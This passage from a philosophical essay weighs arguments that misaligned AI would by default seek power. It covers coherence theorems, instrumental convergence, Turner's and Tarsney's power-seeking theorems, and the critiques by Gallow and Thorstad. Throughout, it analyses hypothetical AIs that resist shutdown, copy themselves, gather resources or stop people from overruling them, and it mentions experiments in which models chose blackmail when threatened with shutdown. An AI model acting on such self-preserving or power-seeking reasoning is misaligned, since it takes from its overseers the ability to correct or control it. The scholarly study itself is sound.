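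This makes coherence arguments respectable evidence, but of unknown strength. People still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of whatever pressure there is to be coherent. As AI Impacts points out, an agent will reform only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to bother, takes the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. Even then it may fail. In AI Impacts' example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas equal to oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

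Competition might favor consistent agents even if agents don't correct their own inconsistencies. In the discussion that followed Yudkowsky's 2026 reply, someone imagined a play stock market in a school where the pupils don't care how much pretend money they finish with and trade to make prices spell out funny numbers. Nobody would take the easy profits, and no theorem rules this out. Someone else answered that those pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the few who traded sensibly to set the prices. Both points seem right, so it matters how closely the world's economy resembles a market that ruins everyone who is inconsistent. Human society doesn't resemble one closely. People who care only about wealth and power do accumulate them, but they don't obviously end up with much more than people who care quite a lot and still take time off. People also avoid dealing with anyone who will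 do anything to win.

Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the results people cite shows that an agent who isn't an expected-utility maximizer will pursue a strategy that is worse for it than another available one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes the four conditions and doesn't show that breaking one of them leaves the agent worse off. Money-pump arguments are meant to show this, but Thornley thinks they fail for the completeness condition. Suppose an agent prefers A to A-minus, which is A with a dollar missing, and has no preference between B and either of them. It could swap A for B and then B for A-minus, and end up a dollar down. But it can avoid any such loss, while keeping its incomplete preferences, by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down.

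A commenter on that post replied that Thornley would need a more compelling argument against completeness, and would also have to rule out other ways of showing that the agent loses. Another defender thought Thornley had attacked too strict a definition. Yudkowsky's own claim is looser, that if you aren't shooting yourself in the foot in one sense or another, we can view you as having a corresponding kind of coherence. That fairly describes a family of useful results, but it doesn't show that an advanced AI *must* be a maximizer. The philosopher Adam Bales set out the argument from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility step by step, and also concluded that it fails.

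### Pseudo-agents and tools

Even if future AIs have goals, they won't be exact utility maximizers, because exact maximization takes more computing than any physical system has. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes towards some outcome without being a utility maximizer, so every real agent is one. Pseudo-agency comes in degrees, which she illustrates with a thermostat. A slightly better thermostat adjusts the heating more cleverly, and a better one still opens and closes the windows. A system much further along the scale keeps your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by rebuilding the house, buying up research laboratories and running a mining empire. She doubts that humans are very far along this scale, but thinks they are far enough to be alarming.

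Grace places what she calls weak pseudo-agents near the thermostat's end of the spectrum. One might tidy your house using a huge number of reflexes like "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It wouldn't look for new ways to tidy, and it has no reflex that would lead it to improve itself. As AI Impacts presents her objection, "goal-directed" may mean different things at different stages of the argument. The kind of goal-directedness that companies will pay for may be much weaker than the kind that makes almost any goal deadly. If a maximizer does awful things whenever its goal is slightly off, it will also do annoying things on a small scale, and customers will prefer something less goal-directed. Many employers already prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. So we might get AIs that plan Walmart's business well but never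 consider altering everyone's brain to sell more groceries.

This objection points to a missing step in the argument, but it doesn't show that tame systems will prevail. Grace grants that there are also incentives to build goal-directed systems. She denies that anyone has measured how strong those incentives are or how much goal-directedness a disaster would require.

In a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why a powerful AI had to be an agent at all. A tool AI would work out which action best serves some purpose and show a person the answer, with its reasoning and the alternatives. An agent would do the same calculation but carry out the action itself. Karnofsky's model for a tool AI was Google Maps, which plans a route but doesn't drive the car.

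The writer Gwern Branwen replied that everyone involved has reasons to turn tool AIs into agents. A person who must approve each step is slow and expensive, so in any competitive business, a firm that lets its AI act without approval will beat one that doesn't. He also argued that agents become more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own experiments, training data and uses of computation will learn more than one that relies on people to choose them.

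Shah argued that Google Maps plans well but doesn't seek power or survival, so the ability to plan can't be what makes a system seek them. One of his critics answered that Google Maps plans inside a map that people supplied, whereas a generally intelligent system builds its own model of the world, which includes the fact that resources are useful. The critic added that it hardly matters who carries out the plan. If people follow a plan they can't understand, they are just acting on the machine's decisions, and if they can understand it, they may as well let the machine carry it out. That last claim is too quick, because checking a plan gives people the chance to refuse it. But Gwern's reply has done well as a forecast, as the spread of AI agents by 2026 shows.

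Karnofsky's objection exposed an undefended premise in 2012. Gwern's reply defended it with reasons about business and learning that don't mention catastrophe, so someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone can still weigh those reasons.

### Amodei's charge

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, brought the complaint to a much larger audience in January 2026 with a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei rejects the view that power-seeking by misaligned AI makes the destruction of humanity inevitable. He says its proponents mistake a vague argument about high-level incentives, "one that masks many hidden assumptions", for definitive proof. One of the most important assumptions, he says, is that AI models are necessarily "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", which they pursue in a clean, consequentialist manner, choosing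 actions only for their results. Anthropic's researchers have found the models far more psychologically complex than that. He adds that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often clean-sounding stories turn out to be wrong. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

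Amodei accuses the pessimists of relying on an undefended premise, which he also thinks is false, but not of arguing in a circle. One reply to his essay, in a discussion titled *On the adolescence of technology*, was that his main error is to call the premise a hidden assumption when it is "a carefully argued conclusion". Yudkowsky and others have indeed argued for the premise at length, but part of their case was the coherence argument, which doesn't establish it.

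A better point in the same reply is that an AI could have many goals and still behave as if it had one. Suppose its utility has two parts, both of which rise towards a ceiling as it spends resources on them, one quickly and one slowly. The AI will soon have almost nothing more to gain from the first and will put nearly everything into the second. For example, suppose *x* units spent on the first goal yield 1 − e^(−x), and *y* units spent on the second yield 1 − 1/(1 + y). An AI with 1,000 units does best by spending about 14 on the first and 986 on the second. The more it has, the more lopsided its spending becomes. So having several goals doesn't guarantee moderate behaviour. But the outcome for people depends greatly on what the first goal is. With 14 units that goal is more than 99.999 per cent satisfied, so if it were the welfare of humanity, people might do very well on the small share.

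Other readers defended something close to Amodei's view, arguing that an AI can be aware of an incentive without acting on it. A capable programming agent might recognise that controlling the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing a piece of software, and still just write the software, because training shaped it to write code, not to maximize the probability that code exists. Human experts often work this way, seeing the right move and making it, while novices laboriously compare consequences. But people couldn't have reached the Moon by habit alone. They evidently use both habit and planning, and today's language models may rely mostly on habit now but come to plan more.

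His critics answered that this describes present systems, and that an AI with no tendency to seek power wouldn't be powerful enough for what people will eventually want from it. They added that even if someone built such an AI, someone else could build a stronger one that does seek power. The claim about what people will want assumes a good deal. If "powerful enough" means able to overcome any obstacle by any means, it follows that the AI would seek power, but a doubter will ask whether curing a disease takes that kind of power. The claim about rivals is stronger because it doesn't require every advanced AI to be a maximizer.

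Amodei also doesn't think that dropping the assumption makes AI safe. He describes models that might conclude that they are in a video game whose object is to defeat all the other players, or develop personalities that we would call paranoid or violent in a person. He says neither would exactly be power-seeking, but either could still end in an attempt to exterminate humanity. His account of the danger therefore doesn't involve a single narrow goal. He rejects the claim that catastrophe is inevitable, which is stronger than the claim that it is the default. He thinks catastrophe could happen in several ways, but he doesn't present any of them as the expected outcome.

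### A reply that needs no theorem

Many defenders no longer rely on coherence. One reply to the charge is, roughly, that developers are building AIs to carry out long and difficult tasks because such AIs are useful. An AI that is good at long tasks has to keep pursuing something when circumstances change and find ways around obstacles. If it is much better at this than people are, and what it pursues gives little weight to human property and welfare, it may take what people need. This could happen even if its goals conflict with one another and change from week to week.

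This argument doesn't depend on von Neumann and Morgenstern, and its first step describes what companies are openly doing. But it moves from "does long tasks" to "has persistent goals" to "would remove people who got in the way", and a critic calls the fault he sees in those moves diagnostic dilution. This means replacing a specific description with a vaguer one, then drawing a conclusion that holds only for the vaguer one. For example, someone could conclude that a woman they are about to meet probably has more than a million children, because the number of her children is a non-negative number that fits into 32 bits of computer memory, and more than 99.9 per cent of such numbers are greater than a million.

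Each description is accurate. The mistake was forgetting, halfway through, that we were counting children. According to the critic, *The Problem*, an essay from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, makes the same mistake. An AI that builds football stadiums must plan, negotiate and deal with setbacks, so it behaves in many ways like something with a goal. The argument is then that goal-pursuing agents in general have reason to eliminate anyone who might interfere with them, so the stadium builder probably would too. But a stadium builder doesn't have to eliminate people to succeed.

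Some simple arithmetic from the replies bears on how bad the mistake is. Suppose that 99 per cent of goal-pursuing agents would eliminate people who threatened their goals, but only 10 per cent of stadium-building AIs would. Then stadium builders can make up at most about 1.1 per cent of goal-pursuing agents, because the 90 per cent of them that are harmless must be among the 1 per cent of all goal-pursuing agents that are harmless. One commenter thought it absurd to treat AIs that do long tasks as such a tiny share of goal-pursuing agents, since they are the standard example. The critic replied that any particular useful behaviour would be a tiny share of all possible behaviours. He added that even if dangerous agents are typically good at long tasks, it doesn't follow that agents good at long tasks are typically dangerous.

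The percentages mean nothing unless we know what process produces the agents, so the critic has found a real gap, much like the one about random minds in Goertzel's reconstruction. He describes two processes that might produce the stadium builder. Developers might assemble it from many smaller AIs, each doing a job close to the one it was tested on, or they might train a single AI in a detailed simulation and watch what it does there. He sees no reason why either process would have to give the stadium builder the drives of agents in general.

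His opponents filled the gap in several ways. Some argued that real builders face corrupt officials, squatters and dishonest contractors, so a successful AI must be able to deal with people who get in its way, and it is hard to specify in advance which people and by what means. The critic grants that adversaries would change things, but replies that an AI that fends off hackers needn't fend off its legitimate owners. Another argument is that running a stadium for the greatest possible income, unlike building one, never ends, so an AI with that aim could always use more of the world's economy. He answered that this replaces a task with a goal, and that we can suppose an AI runs a stadium successfully without supposing that it wants income above everything. The most serious suggestion is that training an AI to pursue many goals might give it the dispositions of goal-pursuers generally, including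 some it never needed. The critic doubts this but admits some evidence for it from experiments in which models chose blackmail when developers told them to put their goal first and threatened to shut them down.

The objection works against anyone who takes success at long tasks as proof that an AI has the dangerous kind of wanting. It doesn't rule out that training produces that kind of wanting, as Yudkowsky and Soares try to show with Y2 and Y3.

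### Which versions need a maximizer

Only the version of the case that says catastrophe follows from intelligence alone needs a strict maximizer throughout. In this version, any sufficiently capable AI would be lethal unless its goals were exactly right. That claim rested on the coherence argument, which proves nothing about behaviour if utilities can attach to whole histories, and assumes the point in dispute if they can attach only to future states.

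Bostrom's version needs an assumption somewhere in between. B3 by itself requires only that an agent has some lasting goal and sees what would help achieve it. But his claim that an agent would gather resources *without limit* requires one for which slightly more is always worth having. A grass-counter that stopped once it was 99.9 per cent sure of the total would need few resources. How common agents that always want more would be is part of the dispute over instrumental convergence, which also involves theorems about power.

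Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't assume a maximizer in Y2, but it comes closer to doing so in Y4. Y2 requires only an AI that keeps steering towards certain outcomes when conditions change, and a muddled pseudo-agent could do that. According to Y4, very few goals are *best served* by a world with flourishing people in it, but what best serves a goal matters only to an agent that looks for the best outcome. An agent that settles for a good enough result might leave people alone, and so might one with a firm rule against killing. Such a rule needn't make the agent useless, just as refusing to commit murder doesn't stop most people from getting rich. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need either an AI close to a maximizer or a separate reason to think that even an AI with untidy goals would use up the resources people need to live.

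The version of the argument that assumes the least concerns loss of control. If people hand most decisions over to AIs that are more capable than they are and have persistent aims of their own, humanity could permanently lose its say over the future even if none of those AIs maximizes anything. This version doesn't beg the question, because its premise about goals is based on commercial incentives that a sceptic can check. But its conclusion is less certain, because an AI with many half-pursued goals might have some regard for people among them, and might be open to correction.

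## Is instrumental convergence an independent premise?

The main reply to the charge is that defenders of the default claim derive the premise that a superintelligence would take what people need from instrumental convergence (B3), rather than assuming it. The argument for B3 is about means and ends in general, so someone who thinks talk of doom is nonsense can still follow and check it. If the reply is right, defenders have given doubters an independent reason to accept the premise, which a question-begging argument fails to do.

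### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The idea goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His first example is a robot that plays chess (quoted in Clark 2026, *The Veto Variable*). Omohundro predicts that, without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety, even though nobody programmed it to do any of this. His later paper *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argued that a system that maximizes expected utility will develop subgoals about getting resources, because most goals take matter, energy or computing power, and more of these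 usually allows a better result.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the thesis in the form most people now discuss. He claims that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. From this he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources.

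Neither argument depends on which final goals an AI has. Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers can reliably give it a goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If it is made by copying a human brain, we can expect it to have roughly that person's motives. The third way, instrumental convergence, is for cases where we know neither. We reason about people the same way. Hardly anyone wants to fill in a tax return, but we can predict that a stranger will do it, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of almost anything else she might want.

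A sceptic who expects AIs to be kind can still accept that convergent means exist. A kind AI working on a cure for a disease would also need electricity, and would have a reason to prefer not to be switched off before it finished.

Bostrom hedges the thesis more than most summaries of it do. An agent might change its own goals, for instance so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. It might have no use for more intelligence, like the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. His claim about *unlimited* resources mainly concerns a singleton, an agent with no significant rivals. With mature technology, a singleton could turn matter and energy into almost anything and could spread through space by launching a single self-copying probe. Even if it wanted only 32 paperclips, it could use spare resources to keep checking the count,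 as long as it gave up nothing to get them and had no better use for them. Bostrom says that agents without such technology, or with equally powerful competitors, may often find that expansion isn't worthwhile.

### Two doors

We can sometimes predict what an agent will probably do without knowing its goals. Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors. The red door leads to outcome 1. The blue door leads to a room where the agent can choose any one of outcomes 2, 3 and 4. All we know about the agent is that it will choose the door that leads to its favourite outcome. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will choose the blue door with probability 3/4. The calculation is the same whether the outcomes are good or bad for people.

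Now suppose that developers have trained the agent, and that 95 per cent of the agents their training produces prefer outcome 1 to all others. The probability that the agent chooses the blue door falls to 5 per cent, and would stay there even if that door led to a thousand outcomes. If all the outcomes were equally likely to be the agent's favourite, having a thousand behind the blue door would make the agent 99.9 per cent likely to choose it.

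The blue door offers more options either way. The prediction changes because the agent's probability of having each possible goal changes. So even if having more options would serve most possible goals, a particular AI may not pursue them. To predict that it will, we also need a claim about where its goals come from.

### The power-seeking theorems

In 2021 Alexander Turner and four co-authors published the best-known mathematical version of the thesis. One of them was Rohin Shah, who devised the twitching robot example. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the world has a finite number of states and the agent's actions move it from one state to another. Each state gives a reward, and later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for acting in each state, and an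 optimal policy earns the highest total of these discounted rewards.

The power of a state *s* is, roughly, how well an agent that starts there could do on average across the reward functions it might have. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the definition as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

V\* is the highest total reward the agent can earn from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

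Turner and his co-authors then compare states by the futures they leave open. Suppose the futures available from state A include a copy of those available from state B, perhaps with the states relabelled. Their first main theorem is that A then has at least as much power as B for most reward functions. Their second is that if two actions lead into separate regions of the world, and one region contains a relabelled copy of the other, entering the larger region is optimal for most reward functions.

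"Most" here means that if any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger region as favour the smaller one. In an example that Thorstad discusses, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut itself down permanently. If shutdown has a reward of 3, two states on the left have 2 each, two on the right have 1 each, and the rest have 0, the agent should shut itself down. But if the 3 changes places with one of the 1s, the agent should go right and stay there. Since only one state is a shutdown state, most shuffles put the highest reward somewhere else, and the agent does best to stay switched on.

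Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the results to agents that don't choose optimally, provided that their decision procedure is "retargetable", meaning that changing its settings can point it at different goals. Turner also found that as the power at stake grows, a larger share of the settings lead the agent to seek it. He predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

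The proofs treat every shuffle of the rewards alike, which has the same effect as giving each outcome behind the doors an equal chance of being the favourite. They don't assume that AIs are hostile or that catastrophe is likely. Developers don't shuffle rewards, and in 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár moved closer to real training by considering only goals that fit how the agent behaved in training. They argued that an agent that learned one of these goals would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark notes that this replaces one idealization with another, because we still need to know which of these goals the agent would actually learn.

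### Tarsney's random agents

The philosopher Christian Tarsney wanted a result that assumes less about the agent's goals and surroundings. In Tarsney (2025), *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, an agent moves through a decision tree where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. Each strategy gives it a lottery, which assigns a probability to each final outcome. The agent maximizes expected utility but may rank the outcomes in any way.

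Tarsney's "random agent" gets its utilities from a random draw that has to meet only three conditions. First, the draw has no bias towards any outcome, so if two outcomes swap utilities, the new assignment is as likely as the old one. Second, it rules out no assignment of utilities in advance. Third, the chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero. These conditions are meant to express our ignorance of what the agent wants.

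He then defines three strengths of convergence. Suppose a ranking puts situation A above situation B, and a random agent must choose between them.

- Under weak convergence, the agent is at least as likely to choose A as B.
- Under strict convergence, it is more likely to choose A.
- Under absolute convergence, it chooses A with probability 1.

Each must hold for every draw that meets the three conditions. To apply them to power, Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. "Wider" can mean several things, and the results depend on which meaning is used.

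Proposition 1 covers cases where A offers every lottery that B offers and at least one more. Convergence is then strict. The best lottery in B is also available in A, so A is never worse, and for some utilities one of the extra lotteries is better. But convergence isn't absolute, because the agent's favourite lottery may be available in both.

In Proposition 2, A expands B's range in every direction. An agent in A can take whatever lottery it would choose in B and move a little more probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would want to do that, so convergence is absolute. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might give an agent this sort of advantage if they improved its chances at whatever it attempted, though he admits that this is quite an idealization.

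Proposition 3 allows the two situations to offer different outcomes, as the doors do. Situation A counts as more powerful than situation B if it offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries and at least one more. Convergence is then only weak, and Tarsney gives an example where the extra choice makes no difference. Going up gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3. Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into one of the two from going down, so going down gives the agent more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will always go up, and one that prefers outcome 2 will always go down. Since the two preferences are equally likely, the agent is no more likely to go down than up.

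All of these results are limited by Tarsney's proof that no ranking of *all* situations by power can be instrumentally convergent, even weakly. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent must choose between two abilities. With a veto, it can eliminate one outcome and get an equal chance (1/9) of each of the others. With a boost, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, with utility 1 for nine outcomes and 0 for the tenth, gets 1 from the veto and 11/12 from the boost. An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the other nine, gets 1/9 from the veto and 1/4 from the boost. To predict which ability a random agent will choose, we have to know which kind of agent is more common, and we can't infer that from ignorance. Most real choices involve trade-offs, so many of them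 may be impossible to rank.

An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an expected-utility maximizer wants, it can't do better than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. If future AIs have a good chance of getting it, Tarsney thinks, most expected-utility maximizers would be tempted to try unless their prospects were already very good or they had a great deal to lose by trying. But if there are many powerful agents, none of them can hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking power is risky, then instrumental convergence may help little in predicting what AIs do.

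Tarsney says that expected-utility maximization is "undeniably a substantive assumption". It describes how an agent pursues its goals and doesn't restrict what those goals are. He is sceptical of the usual argument that training would remove agents that don't maximize expected utility. He also doesn't claim that real AIs' goals would be close to random, and allows that AIs might predictably have values that disincline them to seek power. He says he aimed to show that the instrumental convergence thesis contains a grain of truth, and he has. But his proofs give people no reason to change their minds if they doubt that future AIs will have goals at all, or if they expect developers to choose those goals well.

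### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to the step from the first part of Bostrom's thesis to the second. He points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. To predict whether an agent will pursue something, we need to know the time and effort required, the risks and the alternatives, as well as the benefits.

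To see how much this matters, suppose the agent values each outcome at some number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely and the values independent of one another. Suppose also that using the blue door subtracts *c* from the value of the outcome the agent gets. The agent will then use the blue door with probability 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4. This is 75 per cent when nothing is subtracted, about 50 per cent when *c* is 0.25, and 27 per cent when *c* is 0.5. The number of outcomes behind the blue door also matters. If there are 99 instead of three, the agent will use it in about 74 per cent of cases even when *c* is 0.25. This supports Gallow on ordinary gains in power and Tarsney on enormous ones.

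Gallow adds that if "power" means being able to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then of course it is useful, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody concludes that superintelligent robots will have those. Tarsney has a good answer, which is to define power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. That range doesn't depend on the agent's own ends, so his results have to be proved, even if the proofs are short. They also imply that agents will sometimes take a risk to get more power. Survival, for example, gives an agent more power because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, and can usually do much else.

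Gallow's own calculations give weaker results. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which acts those desires would make rational. In a one-off choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one. With more than two, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's expected value averages over many outcomes, so it is seldom extreme, and an act with a known result is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one of his three-act examples, the probabilities of Sia choosing each act are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Over a series of decisions, Sia also tends to preserve its desires and to choose acts that will give it more choices later. Gallow finds no bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

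The bias towards preserving desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, thinks Bostrom's argument has to answer the unsettled question of what it means to "promote" a goal.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree about survival because Gallow allows Sia to have desires about its own acts as well as their results. A world where Sia is shut down differs from one where it survives but does nothing, and Sia might prefer either. If Sia survives, it can't get exactly the outcome that shutdown would have produced, so survival doesn't simply add options, and Tarsney's first two propositions don't apply. The same problem arises for the coherence arguments. An agent that can care about anything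 is hard to predict, but saying that it cares only about results assumes something about its goals. That assumption is reasonable for AIs whose training rewards results, though Tarsney's theorems can't establish it.

A defender can also challenge Gallow's assumption that desires are randomly sampled. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that his negative results depend on it, as do many arguments for convergence. Human intentions, technical limits and training will constrain the goals of real AIs. Instrumental convergence might therefore be true of goals in general but irrelevant to the goals AIs get, and the biases Gallow identifies might be equally irrelevant.

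Clark tries to avoid assuming any distribution of goals. Suppose an AI has a goal that takes time to achieve, and people could revoke the goal before then. Whatever the goal is, the more likely people are to revoke it, the less of it the AI can expect to achieve, other things being equal. So the AI has an incentive to reduce that chance if the downsides of doing so are small enough. The argument requires that the AI regard its goal as settled, see no benefit in having people correct its mistakes, and have a goal that doesn't depend on the welfare of the people who can overrule it. Clark also concedes that we can't predict what an AI will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. The reply therefore avoids Gallow's objection about random desires but not his objection about the downsides.

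### At any price?

Thorstad divides the instrumental convergence thesis into three claims of increasing strength. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that such agents would probably pursue them so far that succeeding would permanently disempower humanity. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and Thorstad thinks that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish it.

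Thorstad has uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, partly because it may care at least a little about their people.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also does badly on the restatement test. If we add that the AIs would succeed, it is almost the default claim, so people who doubt the default claim will doubt it for the same reasons. Someone who argues for Goal Realization and then relies on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, calling it "instrumental convergence", has begged the question. Betz's strong wording of the premise comes close to this, but Bostrom's official statement doesn't.

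The best answer to the bank example is that a superintelligence would have less to fear from the police than people do. People may refrain from robbing banks because they care about the victims or because they expect to be caught, and the second reason would be weaker for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that a cost is whatever an agent doesn't want, so saying that a superintelligence's costs would be low already assumes something about its desires. That is true of harm to others, but it is less convincing for the risk of failure, since greater ability makes failure less likely whatever the agent is trying to do. So as an AI becomes more capable, our safety depends less on its fear of failure and more on whether it cares about people or has rules it won't break. The bank example doesn't refute convergence, but it shows how heavily the argument for catastrophe depends on assuming that the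 AI is indifferent to us.

Thorstad's objection to the theorems is harder to answer. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, and in each of which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do in the other rooms, so by the second theorem most reward functions favour going there. Either this is a real prediction, and developers have an easy way to make AIs harmless, or a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same. In that case we can ignore the number of states in Dreamland, but then we can't infer much from shutdown being only one state.

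Defenders could plausibly reply that an AI trained to get things done in the world will care about differences between states of the world and hardly at all about differences between dreams. But the prediction then depends on what training makes AIs care about, and very little on counting states.

Thorstad's example about shuffled rewards makes the same point as the blue door with a thousand outcomes behind it. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the two values, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out the way he did. If we added blackmail and murder to the list, most shuffles would favour some crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of his argument, calls the fault "designer neutrality". If we assume almost nothing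 about the people who design AIs, we learn at most that they should use some judgement.

A defender can accept this and still ask whether developers shape an AI's values as reliably as Thorstad's upbringing shaped his. That question is about training, so counting can't answer it. Tarsney also remarks that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. He is right, but those odds would not make catastrophe the default.

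### Independent of what?

Bostrom's argument for Goal Realization works for any final goal that takes time and resources, including benevolent ones, so in that sense the premise is independent of what AIs will want. Goal Pursuit, however, depends on which goals AIs are likely to have, whether those goals concern results or conduct, and what else the AIs value. Defenders who support only Goal Realization and then use Goal Pursuit aren't arguing in a circle, but they haven't defended Goal Pursuit.

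Instrumental convergence depends on goal-directedness. Bales and colleagues observe that only something with goals has instrumental reasons, and the theorems assume an agent that systematically chooses what serves its goals. The thesis is therefore that if an AI is such an agent, certain means will be useful to it. Persuading people who doubt that AIs will be goal-directed requires the arguments about commercial incentives and training. But these doubters may themselves beg the question against a defender if they reject the conditional only because they doubt that it will ever apply.

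The argument for Goal Realization doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff either, since an AI that took forty years to develop would still have a use for electricity. But speed may affect how much we can predict. Bostrom's claim about unlimited resources applies only to an agent without serious rivals, and Tarsney's strongest predictions apply only to one with a good chance at near-absolute power. A sudden lead is one way an AI could get into that position. If it is the only way, defenders who use convergence to predict a takeover also rely on a fast takeoff.

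Indifference is logically separate from instrumental convergence. An AI that loved people would have convergent instrumental reasons too, so having such reasons is no evidence that an AI would be indifferent. Yudkowsky's best-known line, which Gallow quotes, is that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms "which it can use for something else". The part about atoms is instrumental convergence, but the claim that the AI doesn't love you is a second premise that needs its own argument. Loss of control may require less indifference than extinction does. Clark argues that even an AI that correctly aimed at human welfare, and so had no reason to kill anyone, might still have a reason to make sure that people never used their power to overrule it.

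Some other premises are less separate than they look. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's case for AI risk includes two such steps. The first is that it will be much harder to build well-aligned AIs than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use, and the second is that some misaligned AIs will seek power over people. According to Thorstad, the leading arguments for both steps appeal to instrumental convergence. Alignment is said to be hard because it is difficult to find a useful goal that power wouldn't serve, and misaligned AIs are expected to seek power because it is useful for so many goals. The steps are logically independent, but they share evidence, so a successful objection to convergence would weaken both. Treating them as separate support for the default claim counts some of that evidence twice.

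Some dangers would remain without instrumental convergence. People might deliberately build an AI whose final goal was power, as Bales and colleagues note, or an AI might have a goal that was incompatible with human life. But defenders couldn't argue that an AI with an arbitrary and apparently harmless goal, like counting blades of grass, would threaten anybody. Bostrom's argument would have to rely on goals that are harmful in themselves, which training is less likely to produce by accident.

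### What has to be added

Even if Goal Realization is true, a defender needs several more premises to reach catastrophe.

- The AI has goals that extend into the future, and it pursues them persistently enough for more power to be worth having.
- The goals that training produces, and not just most of the goals we could imagine, are ones that power over people would serve.
- The AI has a good chance of getting a great deal of power, at a cost and a risk that it will accept.
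- Its power comes at people's expense. Tarsney shows that this isn't automatic with an example about pizza. If a group of friends are all so deferential that they will accept whatever toppings anyone suggests, each of them has absolute power over the order, and nobody has taken it from anybody else. Agents that want different things and won't defer to one another do have to compete for power.
- The AI doesn't care enough about people, or about their say over the future, to hold back, and it has no firm rule that would stop it.
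- Developers fail to find and remove the tendency before they deploy the AI. Tarsney says it is unclear whether this will turn out to be hard.
- The AI succeeds, and people never recover control. An AI could take some power from people without causing an existential catastrophe, because people might keep enough control to win the rest back.

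## Does the default depend on a fast takeoff?

An AI that tries to seize power is a catastrophe only if it succeeds, and Bostrom's main reason for thinking one could succeed is speed. Suppose the leading AI project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI takes ten years to rise steadily from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman, the leader is never ahead by more than a twentieth of that rise, and rivals and governments have years to react. If the rise takes three months, the leader finishes before the runner-up starts. Bostrom calls a lead big enough for "complete world domination" a decisive strategic advantage. B1 is the claim that the first superintelligence could gain one.

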